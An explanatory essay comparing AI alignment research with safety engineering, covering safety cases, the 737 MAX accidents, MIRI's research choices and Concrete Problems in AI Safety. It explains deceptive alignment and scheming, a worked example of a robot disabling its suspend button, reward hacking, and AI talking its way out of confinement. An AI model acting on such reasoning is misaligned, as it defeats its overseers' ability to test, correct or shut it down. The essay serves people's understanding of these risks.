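# AI alignment and safety engineering: why they developed apart and what attempts to connect them have achieved

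## What safety engineers and alignment researchers each do

Safety engineering is the discipline of finding, reducing and documenting the ways a technical system could cause harm. It developed around boilers, mines, railways, chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and its practitioners work for manufacturers, operators and regulators. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their designers or users intend. The field is much younger, and most of its early members came from computer science, mathematics and philosophy. Both groups want to keep machines from hurting people, but for a long time they had little contact with each other.

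### The engineers' vocabulary

Safety engineers reserve their most demanding methods for safety-critical systems, those whose failure could kill or injure people or badly damage property or the environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, fits this definition in some uses. They take their other basic terms from an international standard, which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A tank of chlorine is a hazard even if it never leaks, while the risk depends on how likely a leak is and how many people live downwind.

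Engineers first try to remove a hazard. If they cannot, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and then someone has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In British practice, the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an operator must keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the phrase to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee.

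Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification. Requirements validation means showing that the written safety requirements, if met, would deal with the hazards. A system can easily pass verification even though its requirements are inadequate. For example, a lift that stops at exactly the load limit in its specification passes verification even if that limit is too high for the cable.

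A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides it into a claim about the system, evidence about its design and construction, and an argument that the evidence establishes the claim. Older safety standards generally specified only the evidence and left the argument unstated. Assurance is the wider work of producing justified confidence that a system has a required property.

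### From environment to assurance case

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2024) reduce the engineering of critical systems to eight steps. They were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they describe themselves as outsiders to AI. They wrote the paper for a conference held by the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Most of their examples come from aircraft flight control, and an autopilot shows how the steps fit together.

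1. *Environment.* The engineers describe the world in which the autopilot will work: the airframe and its aerodynamics, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors, including how each sensor fails and how often.
2. *System requirements.* They state what effect the autopilot must have on that world, leaving aside how it will do so. In altitude-hold mode, for instance, it must keep the aircraft within some range of a chosen altitude.
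3. *Hazard analysis.* They search for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
4. *Safety requirements.* They set constraints and acceptable failure rates. For the gravest failures the usual wording is that nobody expects one in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of the type. They also require defence in depth, several protective layers, so that no single fault leads to catastrophe.
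5. *Requirements validation.* They check that the safety requirements eliminate or mitigate every hazard. A fire-suppression system in the electronics bay deals with fire but can itself fail, which is a new hazard, so the team goes round again until the list stops changing.
6. *System specification.* They write down how the autopilot will work, for example how it turns an altitude error into a movement of the control surfaces. Anything dangerous they notice while doing so goes back to the systems engineers as a possible new hazard.
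7. *Implementation and verification.* They build the autopilot and establish that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. They can do this beforehand, by review, testing and analysis of the code, or in flight, with a separate monitor (a "guard") that checks the autopilot's behaviour as it runs.
8. *Assurance case.* They set out why all this work justifies the claim that the aircraft is safe, in a form that outsiders can challenge and an authority can use in deciding whether to let it fly.

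The eighth step is partly an ideal. Sujan and colleagues point out that aircraft, which are among the safest machines in use, can be certified without a safety case. Makers of airborne software generally follow a guideline called DO-178C. By Rushby's count, it sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, but it does not explicitly explain why meeting them is enough.

The process is elaborate because the safety targets are so strict. Engineers often express the target for a catastrophic failure as a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no company can demonstrate such a rate by running the system and waiting. Confidence has to come largely from understanding how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for two separate judgments, one of how safe the system is and one of how far to trust that estimate. An assessor who is 95% confident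 should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. In their view, a team cannot get from everyday reliability to this level by applying everyday methods with more effort.

### Why aircraft crash when the software works

Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry verifies its software with fairly elementary methods. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation, which may fail because of a missed hazard, a poor description of the environment or a wider organisational failure. This claim matters a good deal for AI, but they cite no survey of accidents to support it. Taken literally, the "all" is too sweeping, since crews and mechanics make mistakes too. As a claim about software, it agrees with Rushby's statement nine years earlier, in 2015, that investigators had traced no serious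 airliner incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty software requirements. Because Rushby made both claims, the earlier one hardly counts as independent confirmation.

They illustrate this with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its new engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing countered this partly with a software function called MCAS, which moved the tail's stabiliser to bring the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger it.

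*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what followed. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Near the end of the flight, the stabiliser moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots trimmed it back, but eventually they no longer fully countered the movements. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, the sensor readings on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died.

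MCAS responded as designed to the sensor reading it received. The error was in the earlier hazard assessment. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it promptly. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the failed sensor that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore never faced the shaking control column and the warnings of disagreeing airspeed and altitude that the same bad sensor set off for the accident crews as the nose dropped. US rules forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, but this did little to constrain the rest of the design once Boeing had rated the hazard as major.

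The Federal Aviation Administration's account of the repairs, FAA (2020), reads much like a rewritten set of safety requirements. The software now uses both sensors, activates once per event, and leaves the pilots enough control to fly by hand. After any foreseeable stabiliser failure, safe flight must no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The agency also listed a maintenance fault. A repairer had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor, and nobody had caught the error. This suggests that the requirements were not the only problem, though a design that tolerated one bad sensor would probably have made the repairer's mistake survivable.

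### What alignment researchers are afraid of

Alignment researchers' central fear is a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. This fear arises from how developers make modern AI. They choose a measure of success and use a training process to adjust the model's internal numbers until it scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line.

The measure used to train a model may be a poor stand-in for what people want, a problem researchers call goal misspecification. In 2016 OpenAI researchers described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding its score. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. Even if the measure is sound, the model may learn a different goal that happened to earn high scores during training. If such a model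 understood that it was in training, it might behave well temporarily to keep training from changing its goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and they often call the covert pursuit of such a goal scheming.

On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same sensor fault, turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches and flew on to their destination. MCAS was too simple to stop them. Alignment researchers worry about systems that could foresee people trying to turn them off and would have a reason to prevent it, since a system that is off can't achieve its goals.

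Much of alignment researchers' practical work is shaping and testing models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Other researchers build tests for unwanted tendencies, or try to work out a model's goals from its internal workings. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, which reduced scheming from over 10% of test cases to under 1%. These percentages can't be compared directly with a failure rate per hour such as 10⁻⁹, but they give an idea of how far apart the two fields' usual numbers are.

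### Where the problem falls in the eight steps

An engineer could classify much of this under familiar headings. A training goal that rewards circling a lagoon is a faulty requirement, which requirements validation is meant to catch. Feakins and colleagues treat goal misspecification as a hazard and deceptive alignment as a hazardous event, meaning one that can cause harm. A model that has learned an unintended goal is a problem of specification and verification, because the finished product differs from what its makers meant to build.

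Bloomfield and Rushby also hold that machine learning makes specification and verification difficult, because nobody has strong knowledge of how a learned system operates in a particular instance. Foundation models are general-purpose models that other companies build into their own products. Their makers do not know where customers will use them, so they struggle with every step from describing the environment to validating the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave that work to the developers of each application, and ask what general claims about the model would help those developers most. An alignment researcher might answer that a model with a bad goal would have that goal in every application, so its maker has a hazard to analyse before it has any customers.

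Deceptive alignment also makes test evidence less reliable. Engineers who test a wing assume that it will bend the same way when nobody is measuring it. That assumption fails for a model that can tell a test from real use, and more tests of the same kind do not restore it. Bloomfield and Rushby propose putting a simpler, well-understood guard around components that nobody can verify well. It is harder to say whether a guard would hold against a system looking for ways past it, and their eight steps include no method for finding out.

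Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has a negligible but real chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity looks infinite, and so does the risk. They fall back on the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", but this weighs cost against benefit and gives little guidance when one of them has no upper limit. Safety engineers and alignment researchers also mean different things by "safety". For Bloomfield and Rushby, safety concerns harm that a system may do to its environment, while security concerns harm that the environment may do to the system. AI researchers use "safety" for a wide range of harms, including deliberate misuse.

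### Two histories

The safety case began in the British nuclear industry. Rushby recounts that the industry started writing safety cases for its designs after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, and that 1965 legislation made them compulsory. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* provides for site licences, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says today's duty comes from the conditions attached to those licences. Other industries followed, often after a disaster. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Within a decade, reportable accidents in that industry had fallen by more than 75%, though it is unclear how much of the fall was due to safety cases. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six industries and found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works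 better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted them because spelling out the reasoning seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit.

Writing on aligned AI began around 2000, the year Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long essay on designing a machine whose goals would remain benevolent. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went on to focus on the mathematics of idealised agents. There were older warnings, such as the mathematician Norbert Wiener's in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

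Safety engineers did some work on AI before alignment existed as a field. Bloomfield and Rushby each published on the assurance of AI software in 1988. Alignment researchers drew on safety engineering much later, and have been writing safety cases for frontier models since 2024. A shared term alone proves little, because people can borrow a term without adopting the method. Judging any attempt to connect the fields requires knowing who took part from each side, which methods one field took from the other, and what anyone did differently afterwards.

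## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's choice of agent theory over verification

In 2013 and 2014, staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, read about safety-critical software and interviewed some of the people who build and verify it. But they put most of their research effort into the mathematics of idealised agents. MIRI published its strategy and edited transcripts of two arguments about it, so its reasons are unusually easy to check.

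### Why an agent with a goal would disable its off switch

Early writers on AI risk had no advanced AI to examine, so they took their picture of one from economics. A rational agent, in this picture, has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and beliefs about how likely each outcome is after each action. The expected utility of an action is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its probability:

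EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The agent takes the action with the highest total.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, defended this picture in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Such a person will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. According to a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann, an agent can avoid every such trap only if it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro thought that an AI able to rewrite its own code would remove its inconsistencies and come close to this ideal.

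Yudkowsky later illustrated the danger with a robot that has to fill a cauldron. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a transcript of a talk at Stanford, the robot's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The following probabilities are invented. The robot has a 95% chance of success if nobody interrupts it. There is a 10% chance that somebody will press its suspend button before it finishes. Disabling the button takes a little time and lowers the chance of success to 94%.

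| Utility of suspension | Leave the button alone | Disable it first | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.855 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Under the original goal, suspension is worth 0 because the cauldron stays empty. The robot therefore disables the button if it puts the chance of a press above about 1%, even without a survival instinct. If the designers make suspension worth 1, the robot presses the button itself, since that is easier than carrying water.

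The designers could instead make suspension worth exactly what the robot expects from carrying on, which is 0.95. That removes both incentives but leaves the robot with no reason to keep the button working. If taking the button's battery would raise its chance of success to 96%, the robot would take it. Yudkowsky described the general flaw, which is that the robot acts as though nobody will ever press the button and may build helpers that ignore the button. He called designing a better robot an open problem.

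The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to a system that has the button in its model of the world, can affect it, and plans towards a fixed goal. The theorem does not show that a trained AI will be such a system. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports the researcher Eric Drexler's view that automated AI development could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent of this kind. It also reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's opposing worry that people would find goal-driven agents too useful not to build.

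### From one robot to almost any goal

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) used chess as one example of the problem. A programmer who wants a program to play better than its author cannot write in the moves. The programmer has to write a search for winning moves instead, and gives up predicting the exact moves. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky added that people can still predict that such a program will win. As a system becomes more capable, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes more certain to get what its utility function ranks highly. This largely explains the appeal of decision theory, since it is natural to study goals if a future machine's goal is the only thing about it that allows a prediction.

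Omohundro extended the argument to machines with harmless goals. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess would resist being unplugged, just as the cauldron robot would. It would also protect its utility function from changes, because a robot with a different goal would play less chess. It would acquire computers and energy because they would help it win more games.

Bostrom's version, as Everitt and colleagues summarise it, combines two claims. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine would not abandon a goal because it was silly. He also claims that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation, self-improvement and resources. Together these claims imply that most goals are dangerous in a sufficiently powerful agent, unless its designers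 have chosen the goal very carefully. Such an agent could harm people without any component failing, so a search for faulty parts would miss the problem, though safety engineers also have methods for finding other hazards.

### A call for "safety engineering"

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed a new field called "AI Safety Engineering". Yampolskiy was a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Fox was a research associate at the institute, which counted the paper among its own output in its *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014).

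Yampolskiy and Fox's "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" called for machines with human-friendly values that they would provably keep while redesigning themselves. Despite its title, the paper did not propose applying safety engineers' methods to AI. Its "grand challenge" was to develop a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement. Ideally, each generation would supply a proof of safety for outsiders to check. Yampolskiy and Fox admitted that this might be impossible. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, so an AI might be unable to prove that its successors are safe.

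Their paper contains no hazard analysis and no method for doing one. By "trained AI safety engineers" they mean people who know the AI's design, the environment that confines it, and the latest work in machine ethics. They name decision theorists, neuroscientists and computer scientists as the specialists they want to involve.

An engineer would recognise some of Yampolskiy and Fox's other proposals, such as keeping an AI in sealed hardware and letting people ask it only questions with a few fixed answers. For example, a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer could ask which to test first. A bad answer would delay the cure by three years, but the scientist would still find it. Yampolskiy and Fox considered confinement a stopgap, because a superhuman AI could probably persuade people to release it.

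MIRI later used the term "safety engineering" differently. In *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, posted at the end of 2015, Nate Soares compared AI with a flight to the Moon. In his analogy, safety engineers keep the rocket from exploding and provide an escape system, while alignment theorists are like people who must invent calculus before they can plot a course. Soares noted that Yampolskiy's "safety engineering" included research that MIRI would call alignment. He considered safety engineering indispensable but inseparable from building AI, and he expected AI engineers to do more and more of it. He thought alignment theory needed help more.

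### What MIRI asked the engineers

MIRI chose mathematics before most of its recorded contacts with engineers. In April 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematical research into "Friendly AI", its name for a self-improving AI with humane values. It compared this with strategy research, philosophy and writing introductions to the subject, but not with verification.

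MIRI gave two main reasons for this choice. The first was that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory, which gave MIRI a comparative advantage. The second was that mathematics would attract academic attention more easily, because a mathematician can work on a precisely stated problem without caring about AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one draft within hours of its release.

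In August 2013, MIRI published *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey of what engineers and AI researchers had written about systems that people can inspect. Testing a black box gives some confidence, but an inspectable system allows further checks. The most powerful AI methods, including neural networks, tended to be the hardest to inspect. MIRI quoted John Fox, a British researcher in medical AI, who said that a proof that software meets its specification is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee hazards. In a footnote, Fox listed hazard analysis among several methods that share this weakness.

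Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, also interviewed Fox, in *John Fox on AI safety*. Fox described a project from the early 1990s to design medical AI systems that people could trust to make decisions safely. He had assumed that AI researchers would accept a duty of care, as drug companies must, but by the time of the interview he thought this naive. In his view, suppliers put customers first and safety last, and he expected AI to need regulation like that for medicines.

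Fox thought standard techniques such as HAZOP (hazard and operability study) were probably good enough for simple household and hospital robots. But he saw no convincing reason to believe that existing methods could guarantee the safety of an AGI, because it would face hazards that its designers could not anticipate. Fox had spent decades trying to make AI safe by engineering, and his doubts support MIRI's view that it needed something new, although he did not suggest decision theory as the remedy.

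Muehlhauser's other interviewees included Gerwin Klein, who had worked on formally verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, and Roger Schell, a computer security specialist. MIRI later cited Klein's remark that anything that helps people think about a system will help them verify it. It used the remark to support research on questions such as which prior probabilities an ideal reasoner should have.

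### Autopilots, Mars rovers and smiles

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser argued about strategy with three visitors: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford and now head of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) described the visitors as members of the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good.

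In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) also released, Muehlhauser compared a safe AI with autopilot software and with a robot bound for Mars. The makers of such a robot test some parts statistically, prove properties of others, and add spare hardware. Yudkowsky accepted the comparison as an introduction for newcomers but thought the real problem was harder, because an AI that modifies itself could damage its goals with each change, and a superintelligence would face choices that no earlier test had covered. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because Mars is a simple environment.

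Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. It makes them happy 10,000 times in a row because that is its only way to get smiles. Once it can produce smiles directly, it has no more reason to make people happy, and its programmers could not have predicted this from its good record. Steinhardt and Amodei found the example implausible because an AI that knew enough about people to make them smile seemed unlikely to have such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and smiles perfectly well, but its programmers would misunderstand its goal because they knew only its record.

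They also disagreed about methods. Steinhardt expected that logical approaches would not scale to human-level AI and that statistical ones could be very robust. The first half of this prediction has held up well, since today's most capable models are trained neural networks. But Yudkowsky's point about test records applies to trained networks at least as much as to hand-written programs. Amodei and Steinhardt later co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which restated several such worries as problems in machine learning.

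### Steinhardt's proposal and the draft on trustworthy programs

Steinhardt talked to Muehlhauser again in January 2014, and MIRI (2014) published an edited paraphrase. He suggested that MIRI begin with the harm that poorly engineered systems cause. People rely on more and more autonomous systems, so somebody needs to work out how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Researchers could accept this without accepting MIRI's views on superintelligence. He also recommended treating the problem as a sliding scale, from today's systems to those a few decades away, and starting at the easy end.

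Muehlhauser answered that he had drafted something along these lines "a while back", titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs". He thought the approach was worthwhile, but said some people disliked it because they expected it to attract researchers to work of hardly any value. He did not name these people or say what happened to the draft. He later conceded that it might be hard to use this framing to get researchers to work on what Yudkowsky considered useful.

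His own opinion was closer to Steinhardt's than MIRI's programme suggested. He thought that program synthesis, the automatic construction of software from a specification, might be more likely to help than MIRI's decision theory, though he wasn't sure. He imagined an AI with a small, formally verified decision-making core and unverified parts around it for vision and movement. But he doubted that engineers could move smoothly from easy cases to hard ones. They can test a self-driving car, turn it off, adjust it and test it again, but he did not expect a self-improving AGI to allow this.

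He was also disappointed that some people at MIRI's workshops had treated the problems as logic puzzles, and said they could work all day close to the subject without producing anything useful. He reported that those who kept asking how an AI would use the result had made by far the most progress. His account undercuts one of the reasons MIRI had given nine months earlier, that mathematicians could contribute whether or not they cared about AI risk.

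Steinhardt pointed out a gap that might have interested both sides. Specialists in program analysis were fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, but writing formal requirements that captured what people wanted was much harder. Few people worked on that problem because everyone knew it was difficult.

### Requirements without hazard analysis

In August 2014 MIRI organised a long post around much the same gap, whether or not Steinhardt had prompted it. Verification-directed research would help people confirm that a future AI matches its specification, through tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings and larger libraries of verified software. Requirements-directed research would examine what people should want from an AGI and which kinds of agent could provide it. Its topics included agents whose goals stay stable while they modify themselves, emergency tripwires,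 and ways for an AI to improve its model of what its users want.

MIRI described agent theory and verification as complementary, and its own approach as mostly requirements-directed, which it expected to improve understanding of the whole problem. It also found the relevant mathematics "much less crowded", with no established subfield to supply open problems, supervisors or places to publish. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* likewise favours topics that are tractable and uncrowded.

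Bloomfield and Rushby, who blame modern aircraft failures on flawed requirements validation, would presumably agree that requirements deserve attention. But engineers derive safety requirements from hazards in an environment they have described, whereas MIRI derived its requirements from mathematical models of ideal agents, partly because nobody could say where people would use an AGI or how it would work. This made the results general but left it unclear whether any real system would resemble the models.

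Verification remained part of MIRI's work. MIRI's *New paper* reports that in 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar presented a paper on reflection in theorem provers, the software that checks mathematical proofs, and won a grant from the Future of Life Institute to continue. A method therefore moved from verification into alignment research. MIRI also borrowed quotations and vocabulary from safety engineering, but no procedure for finding hazards. These documents show no sign that the contact changed the engineers' own practice.

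### A new hazard, a community, or indifferent researchers

In 2014, MIRI said that AGI presents a new kind of hazard, an AI that acts to look safe to its inspectors, much like what researchers now call deceptive alignment. This is a serious reason to doubt ordinary test evidence, and Fox's pessimism about existing methods adds some weight to it, but it is a weaker reason to prefer agent theory. The most direct answer to such an AI is a better way of looking inside it, which MIRI's own list put under verification. A team doing a hazard analysis could also have listed deception as something to look for. The April 2013 announcement that set the direction mentions comparative advantage and academic attention, but not this hazard.

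The influence of the community around MIRI is easier to trace. LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking, grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. Muehlhauser remarked in 2013 that donors and workshop participants most often said they had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. People who arrive this way are more likely to know decision theory than fault trees. MIRI also depended on donations, and *MIRI update and fundraising case* is an appeal to effective altruists. An organisation funded this way does not have to satisfy a customer or a regulator, as a safety engineer does. MIRI's preference for uncrowded topics also matches the way effective altruists commonly compare causes, by how important, tractable and neglected they are.

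Still, effective altruists did not push MIRI towards agent theory. No document shows a donor asking for decision theory, and Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt, who belonged to the movement, were among the plan's sharpest critics. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder from the same movement, later spent over 100 hours trying to write down the case for this type of research and were not satisfied with the result. MIRI also recruited from outside its own circle. According to its *2013 in Review*, about half of the 23 people who applied for and attended its workshops that year had had little or no previous contact with it. The community seems to have shaped who was available and how they ranked problems, which is probably enough to explain why verification never appeared among the options in 2013.

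Many established researchers were uninterested. Muehlhauser complained that AI scientists would tell him AGI was 300 years away and then admit they had never studied the question. Fox said most AI professionals regarded safety as science fiction or as irrelevant to interesting science. Steinhardt more charitably suggested that researchers saw no connection between decision theory and safety and were waiting for a well-defined next problem. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it fairly easy to rally people behind safety issues, but Yudkowsky flatly disagreed.

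All this evidence concerns AI researchers, however. It can explain why MIRI felt it had to do the work itself, but not why it did so without safety engineers. MIRI's complaint about verification was that too many people already worked on it, which does not suggest indifference. Fox told Muehlhauser that his field had much to learn from people who study superintelligence, and that experience with medical AI might help to ground their debates. The published interview ends without a proposal for joint work.

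## How machine learning, engineering assurance and alignment theory judge evidence of safety

Amodei and Steinhardt, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, found another way to interest researchers in alignment. In June 2016, they and four co-authors from Google Brain, OpenAI and Berkeley restated its worries as problems that machine learning researchers could start on immediately. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which led to needless speculation. Google (2016) also called most earlier discussion hypothetical and speculative when it announced the paper.

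### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate the problems.

- *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, and its goal mentions only cleaning.
- *Reward hacking.* The designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. Nobody has time to advise it on every object, so it has to learn from occasional answers.
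- *Safe exploration.* It may experiment with ways of mopping, but it must not find out by experiment what a wet mop does in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift.* A robot that learned its job on factory floors may damage an office with harsh cleaning materials.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a badly chosen objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when the objective is sound but checking it often would take too many resources. In the other two problems, the objective is right, and the harm comes from how the system learns or from what its training data left out.

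*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines an accident as a case where a system built and deployed for an intended task produces harmful and unexpected results. The 737 MAX crashes fit this definition but not the paper's five problems, which cover only mistakes in choosing an objective and in learning. They leave out a miscalibrated sensor or a wrong assumption about how quickly pilots react. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases to look for what the classification misses.

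OpenAI's post *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, which announced the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, equates preventing accidents with ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want. The two are equivalent only if what people want includes avoiding hazards nobody has thought of yet, which hazard analysis is meant to find.

### What the 170 references leave out

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, cites 170 works. Judging by their titles, none is about hazard analysis, safety cases or safety standards. The closest are three papers on formally verifying aircraft and traffic control. "Concrete Problems" calls the work on aircraft collision avoidance impressive but notes that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. It also takes some ideas from control engineering, such as reachability analysis, which works out what states a machine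 can get into. It says that accidents occur in almost any engineering discipline but may matter especially in AI, citing only a blog post by Steinhardt.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that their methods would not replace extensive testing or careful thought by designers about how each system could fail. They wanted something more because a designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase but cannot list everything else it might break. The programmer of a robot helicopter can tell it to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but Amodei and colleagues did not expect that to be true of an agent running a power grid. Engineers often deal with long lists of hazards by restricting where a machine may operate, but the paper was about agents whose range of action was growing.

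The paper brought alignment into machine learning and had an early effect there. OpenAI reported that some of the paper's problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, its collection of environments for testing learning agents. The six authors all worked at AI companies or universities, and nothing in the paper indicates that a safety engineer took part.

### Varshney's definition of safety

Five months earlier, Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, had drawn on the engineering literature in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) to define safety as the reduction or minimisation of risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as harmful only if its severity passes some threshold, so a poorly compressed film is not a safety problem. Risk here means the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities,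 which more knowledge could in principle remove.

Standard machine learning deals with only part of this. Suppose a model h receives an input X, the right answer is Y, and L is a penalty for the difference between the model's answer and the right one. The model's risk is the expected penalty:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so developers minimise the average penalty over m training examples instead:

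R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

As m grows, this average approaches the true risk, provided that the examples come from the same population as the cases the model will be used on. Varshney pointed out that they may not. Even if they do, they may include hardly any rare cases, and the model's answers in those cases depend on assumptions built into the learning method. A hospital may also use the model on only a handful of patients, who gain little from a good long-run average. Finally, the penalty usually measures the distance between two numbers rather than any injury an error causes. For example, a model that diagnosed 990 of 1,000 patients correctly would score 99%, even if the ten it got wrong were the only ten with a dangerous disease.

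Varshney also looked for machine learning counterparts to four engineering strategies:

| Strategy | Engineering example | Machine learning counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | A model that people can interpret, or one that uses only causes of the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A structure that can bear more than its design load | Training for the worst plausible conditions instead of the average |
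| Safe failure | An electrical fuse | A model that declines to answer and refers the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits and posted warnings | Open data, public audits and software that guides its users |

The third strategy needs care because models usually decline to answer when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers, and distance from that boundary means very little where there were no training examples. Varshney therefore recommended sending every case with a rare combination of features to a person.

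Varshney worried about models that support people's decisions in medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only make recommendations usually have limited potential for harm, and concentrated on agents that act directly. The later paper does not cite the earlier one, which is a little surprising because both discuss models that should ask a person for help in unfamiliar conditions.

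Varshney brought a definition of safety and a set of safety strategies from engineering into machine learning. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) extended them to software-controlled machines and other applications. But the 2016 definition came without a procedure for finding hazards, and Varshney did not test any of the strategies experimentally.

### What each field accepts as proof

Suppose somebody claims that a robot will not disable its off switch. A machine learning researcher would probably run the robot in 1,000 simulated offices and report how often it disabled the switch. A safety engineer would ask what could make the switch fail, whether a separate cutoff exists, and what evidence supports the answers. An alignment theorist would ask whether the robot's goal gives it a reason to disable the switch.

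Machine learning researchers generally show progress with average scores on shared benchmarks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Benchmarks let anyone compare two methods and check a reported improvement. Amodei and colleagues adopted this standard for alignment. They proposed experiments for each problem, including a set of toy environments with hidden dangers that could serve as a benchmark for safe exploration.

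Aircraft makers have to show, with a supporting argument, that dangerous failures are rare enough. The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), links the acceptable frequency of a failure to its severity. A "major" failure condition may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million. A catastrophic one, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. This limit applies to each catastrophic condition separately. According to the FAA, a calculation alone is generally not enough, and the maker must also justify the assumptions and data behind it.

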